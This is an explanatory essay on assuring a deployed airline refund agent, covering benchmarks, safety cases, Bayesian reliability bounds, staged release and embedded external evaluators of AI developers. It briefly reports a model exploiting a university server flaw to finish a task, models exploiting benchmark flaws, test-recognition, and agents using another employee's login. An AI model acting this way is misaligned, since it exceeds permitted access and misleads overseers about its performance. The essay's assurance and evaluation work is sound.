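Benchmark results and experience with deployed systems agree on some points. The Princeton group found that severe violations were rare but still occurred with the best agents, and the incidents fit that pattern. Practitioners often limit agents to a small number of steps, which fits the finding that many agents can do a task but don't succeed every time. A business that can't accept failure half the time may limit an agent to ten steps even if the agent has a time horizon of many hours at a 50% success rate.

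The 2025 faults are harder to reconcile with benchmark results. A benchmark score describes a model as it ran on the day of the test, but customers buy a service that the supplier keeps changing. In August 2025 users noticed a decline in performance that the supplier's evaluations had missed. An airline that tested its agent thoroughly in July would have had no reason to expect the decline.

The clearest conflict is over persistence. In the Princeton tests, most agents kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed, which the researchers counted as robustness. Claude Mythos Preview also kept going after a tool failed, but it did so by exploiting a flaw in a university's server. It would get full credit on a benchmark that scores only the final answer. Park lists two web-search benchmarks, BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, among the evaluations in which Anthropic saw models exploit such flaws.

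High scores on such tests may therefore partly reflect behaviour that an operator would forbid. The Princeton group's check for broken rules reduces this problem, but a judge model can only apply the rules it is given. The instructions in the Philadelphia test had no rule about forms. When the airline tests how its agent handles a broken refund tool, it should count a correct refund as a failure if the agent used another employee's login to pay it.

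## How an assurance case combines the evidence

By now the airline could have test results from past conversations, a check in its refund tool and a weekly sample of live conversations that staff mark. Somebody still has to decide whether this evidence justifies letting the agent pay refunds. Engineers in older industries set out the reasons for such a decision in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. If the property is safety, they call it a safety case.

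*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers build these cases. The engineers start with a broad claim, such as that an aircraft's control system is acceptably safe. They search for hazards systematically, for example by working backwards from an accident to everything that could cause it. Then they split the claim into smaller ones about components and procedures, until tests or proofs can support each one. This works well when the same inputs always produce the same outputs and nobody changes the system between certifications, but the airline's agent meets neither condition.

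### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an established fact, such as a test result, and an argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. A case also states the conditions under which the claim should hold, called its context, and the doubts that could defeat the claim, which engineers call defeaters.

Suppose the airline claims that its agent can't give away more than €300 on a booking without staff approval. As evidence, testers sent the refund tool 5,000 requests for larger payments, and it rejected them all. The unstated argument is that the agent can give away value only through the refund tool. An engineer who knows that the agent can also issue travel vouchers has found a defeater, which shows that the claim is false even though the test results are correct.

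Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims in them into three types:

- Assertion-based claims state that a system is safe, either outright or compared with something else, such as its previous version.
- Constrained claims hold only within stated limits. In one variant, the system must also move to a safe state when it leaves those limits, for example by handing over to a person.
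- Capability-limited claims rest on something the system can't do. The reason may lie outside the model, such as a tool it has no access to, or inside it, such as a trained tendency to refuse.

The distinction between what is inside the model and what is outside it matters most for the airline. Whenever the model changes, the airline needs new evidence for claims that rest on the model's own tendencies, but not for claims that rest on the refund tool.

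Some arguments in the review show that several layers of protection together meet the requirements. Others compare the system with a baseline, estimate the remaining risk, explain and remove the causes of failure, or appeal to a recognised standard. The evidence includes tests, benchmarks, records of use, expert judgement, risk models, formal proofs and studies of a model's inner workings. These categories overlap, and most real cases need several.

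Many of the reviewed cases compare a system with a baseline without saying whether anyone has shown the baseline to be acceptable. Many don't say how recent or repeatable their evidence is, and at most a tenth of the studies link their claims to monitoring after release. Lee and colleagues therefore propose templates that pair each kind of claim with suitable arguments and evidence. Anyone who fills in a template must state the threshold or comparison, the standard the evidence has to meet, and the events that require a new check.

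### A case for the airline's agent

The airline could use its first requirement as its main claim, limited to a period and a use. The claim would be that from January to March, at most one chat request in 200 ends with a wrong booking or refund, in ordinary and disrupted weeks alike. The agent described so far would not meet this after a snowstorm, because it makes too many mistakes on refunds for trips with several legs.

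The airline can narrow the agent's job instead of waiting for a better model. The refund tool already sends payments above the limit to staff, and it can also send them every refund for a multi-leg trip. Suppose the agent fails on 0.1% of everything else, the rate given earlier for seat changes. The case then has five steps.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
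| The agent fails on at most one simple request in 200 | At most two failures in 1,260 randomly chosen past requests | Next quarter's requests may differ |
| The refund tool pays only simple refunds within the limit | Tests or a proof of the tool's check | Another tool, such as vouchers, may give away the same value |
| Complicated refunds reach staff | A sample of chats about trips with several legs | The agent may refuse a valid claim without calling the tool |
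| Staff settle them correctly | A second employee reworks a sample | Nobody has measured staff errors after a snowstorm |
| The airline notices if results get worse | Weekly samples and nightly replays of old requests | Small increases take weeks to show |

The restriction in the refund tool makes the agent much easier to test. Testing it on its original job would have taken about 12,000 requests. Now that it handles only simple requests, the airline can mark 1,260 instead, and the agent has an 87% chance of passing. To show that the refund limit holds, the airline needs no evidence about the model, because the check works whatever the model writes. The limit also keeps any unapproved overpayment on one booking to €300 or less.

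The weakest step is the work of the staff. After a snowstorm, half of the requests are complicated refunds. If the agent gets 0.1% of the simple requests wrong and staff get 1% of the complicated ones wrong, the overall failure rate is

$$0.5 \times 0.1\% + 0.5 \times 1\% = 0.55\%$$

which breaks the main claim even though the agent did its part. Staff would have to get at least 99.1% of these refunds right, or 99.5% if the agent is only as good as its test has shown. They would also be very busy. At 1,000 requests an hour and five minutes for each complicated refund, the work would take about 42 people, compared with four or five in a quiet week. The airline should probably spend its next month of testing on the hand-over, not on the model. The fallback program that refunds cancelled flights would also reduce the load.

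### How far confidence adds up

The main claim depends on every step, so the doubts accumulate. If a case has steps with doubts $d_1, \dots, d_m$, where each $d_i$ is the probability that a step is wrong, then

$$P(\text{at least one step is wrong}) \le d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_m$$

If an assurance case depends on five steps that each deserve 95% confidence, the whole case may deserve as little as 75%, depending on how the steps are related. Multiplying the five figures gives 77%, but that is correct only if the steps are independent.

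Two separate arguments for the same claim should make it more credible, but people easily overestimate the gain. Suppose the replayed conversations and the weekly live sample each have a 5% chance of being misleading about the agent's failure rate. If their errors were independent, the chance that both are misleading would be 0.25%. But the same staff mark both, using the same guide to the fare rules. If an error in that guide accounts for three of the five percentage points, the chance that both are misleading is still about 3%.

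Engineers often have reasons to trust a system before they test it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) lists such reasons as a long record of use elsewhere, earlier close analysis of the code, and the quality of the development process. Conservative Bayesian inference combines these reasons with test results. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the assessor states a few beliefs, considers every prior distribution that fits them, and reports the result from the least favourable one.

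For example, suppose the airline's engineers are 90% sure that the refund tool's check has no faults and so never fails. They have no view on how often it would fail if it did have one. The airline wants to know whether it fails on fewer than one payment in 1,000. The least favourable assumption is that a faulty check fails only slightly more often than that, because a worse one would probably have failed during the test. If $\theta$ is the initial belief, $b$ the acceptable failure rate and $n$ the number of tests without a failure, the final confidence is at least

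$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the guaranteed confidence is 96%. If the engineers had started at 50%, it would be 73%. A single failure would prove that the check has a fault and reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero.

The formula works much less well for the model. Nobody could defend the belief that a language model never makes a mistake, and with $\theta = 0$ the result is zero however long the test. The engineers would have to defend a weaker belief, for example that the agent's failure rate is probably below one in 500. They also can't count the same evidence twice, so if the 1,000 tests made them 90% sure, they can't use those tests again to raise their confidence.

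The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims, and derives conservative bounds that don't need the assumption. In the extreme case, if all 1,000 test payments ran the same few lines of code in the same way, they would provide little more evidence than one test, and confidence would stay near 90%.

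### What to redo after a change

An aircraft's software stays fixed after certification, but the airline rents its model from a supplier, who may update it. Lee and colleagues point out that such updates can be outside the system owner's control, so earlier evidence can stop applying even if the owner changes nothing. The assurance case should therefore record which evidence each change affects.

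| Change | Evidence that still applies | What the airline has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model or edited prompt | Tests of the refund tool, staff error rates | All tests of the agent's answers |
| New tool, such as vouchers | Tests of the refund tool's own check | The search for other ways to give away value, and all tests of the agent's answers |
| New fare rules | Tests of the refund tool's limit | The correct answers to affected requests, then the tests of agent and staff |
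| Lower refund limit | Most tests of the agent's answers | A test that the limit applies in open conversations, and the staffing estimate |
| More passengers or fewer staff | Tests of the agent and the refund tool | The hand-over at peak load |

Adding a tool affects the agent's other answers because the model reads a description of every tool it can use.

Repeating the test is practical because the case requires so little of the model. Marking 1,260 requests at five minutes each takes 105 hours, so the airline could do it every month with less than one full-time employee. Before starting the test, the airline can run the new version on its fixed set of old requests and reject it if it does clearly worse. If the supplier lets customers keep an older version for a while, the airline should stay on that version until the new one passes.

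### Releasing the agent in stages

The agent can start work before the airline completes the whole case. In a first stage, staff could settle every request while the harness records what the agent would have done. The staff's decisions would provide correct answers at almost no extra cost, as long as staff don't see the agent's proposal, which could bias them. The airline should spread the comparison over several weeks, because it would receive 1,260 requests in little more than an hour, which might not include a storm or strike.

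The agent could then pay simple refunds by itself, up to €50 at first, then up to €150 and finally €300. While the limit is €50, the harness can keep recording the agent's proposals for larger refunds, which provides evidence for the next stage before the limit rises. Expensive tickets may have different rules, so success with refunds under €50 doesn't show that the agent can handle larger ones.

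The airline can also try a new version on a small share of passengers first. If an edited prompt unexpectedly raised the failure rate to 2.6%, the agent would fail about 620 times a day if it handled all 24,000 requests, but only about six times if it handled 1% of them. The airline should decide beforehand which results would lead it to move the agent back a stage, because otherwise managers who have already cut staff will be tempted to explain bad results away.

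### Objections to assurance cases

The company that wants to release a system usually writes the case, and it can choose evidence that makes the system look good. Even people acting in good faith can do this. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that many of the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the danger. Listing defeaters helps only if somebody has a reason to find them. The airline could have someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the release look for them, and publish the threshold before testing starts. An assurance case at least makes the reasoning explicit, so a critic can challenge a particular step.

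A case also can't list failures that nobody has thought of. Random samples of real requests partly solve this, because staff count every wrong outcome whatever its cause. But samples are unlikely to catch rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests has about a 1% chance of appearing among 1,260. The airline can accept that risk if the refund tool limits how much money each mistake can lose, but the developer of a powerful general model may have no similar limit on harm. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

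Some models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason why testing only a finished model isn't enough. Recognition is a serious problem for tests of dangerous behaviour, which often need invented situations. The airline has an easier task because it can mark live conversations after they end, and those contain no test to recognise. If the agent does clearly better on replayed requests than on live ones of the same kind, the airline should use only the live results.

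### Who checks the developers

Outside assessors are beginning to work inside the companies that make the leading models. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team's six members have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

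METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redaction can matter. It examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October terms gave it, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what important evidence is missing, but they have to take much of the argument on trust.

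OpenAI named four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ.

According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the pilot's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

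In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings.

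Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as valuable, voluntary work but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

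Who pays the evaluators is another difficulty. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot beyond its computing costs. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

All these assessments concern frontier risks, such as models that deceive their developers or speed up AI research. None of them measures how often a customer-service agent pays the wrong refund, so the airline can't use them in place of its own tests. But the airline can copy some of their terms. An outside auditor should draw its own sample from the airline's logs, work out the correct refunds without seeing the agent's decisions, and publish the failure rate. The airline could redact passengers' names, and the auditor should be free to say what else it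 wasn't allowed to see.
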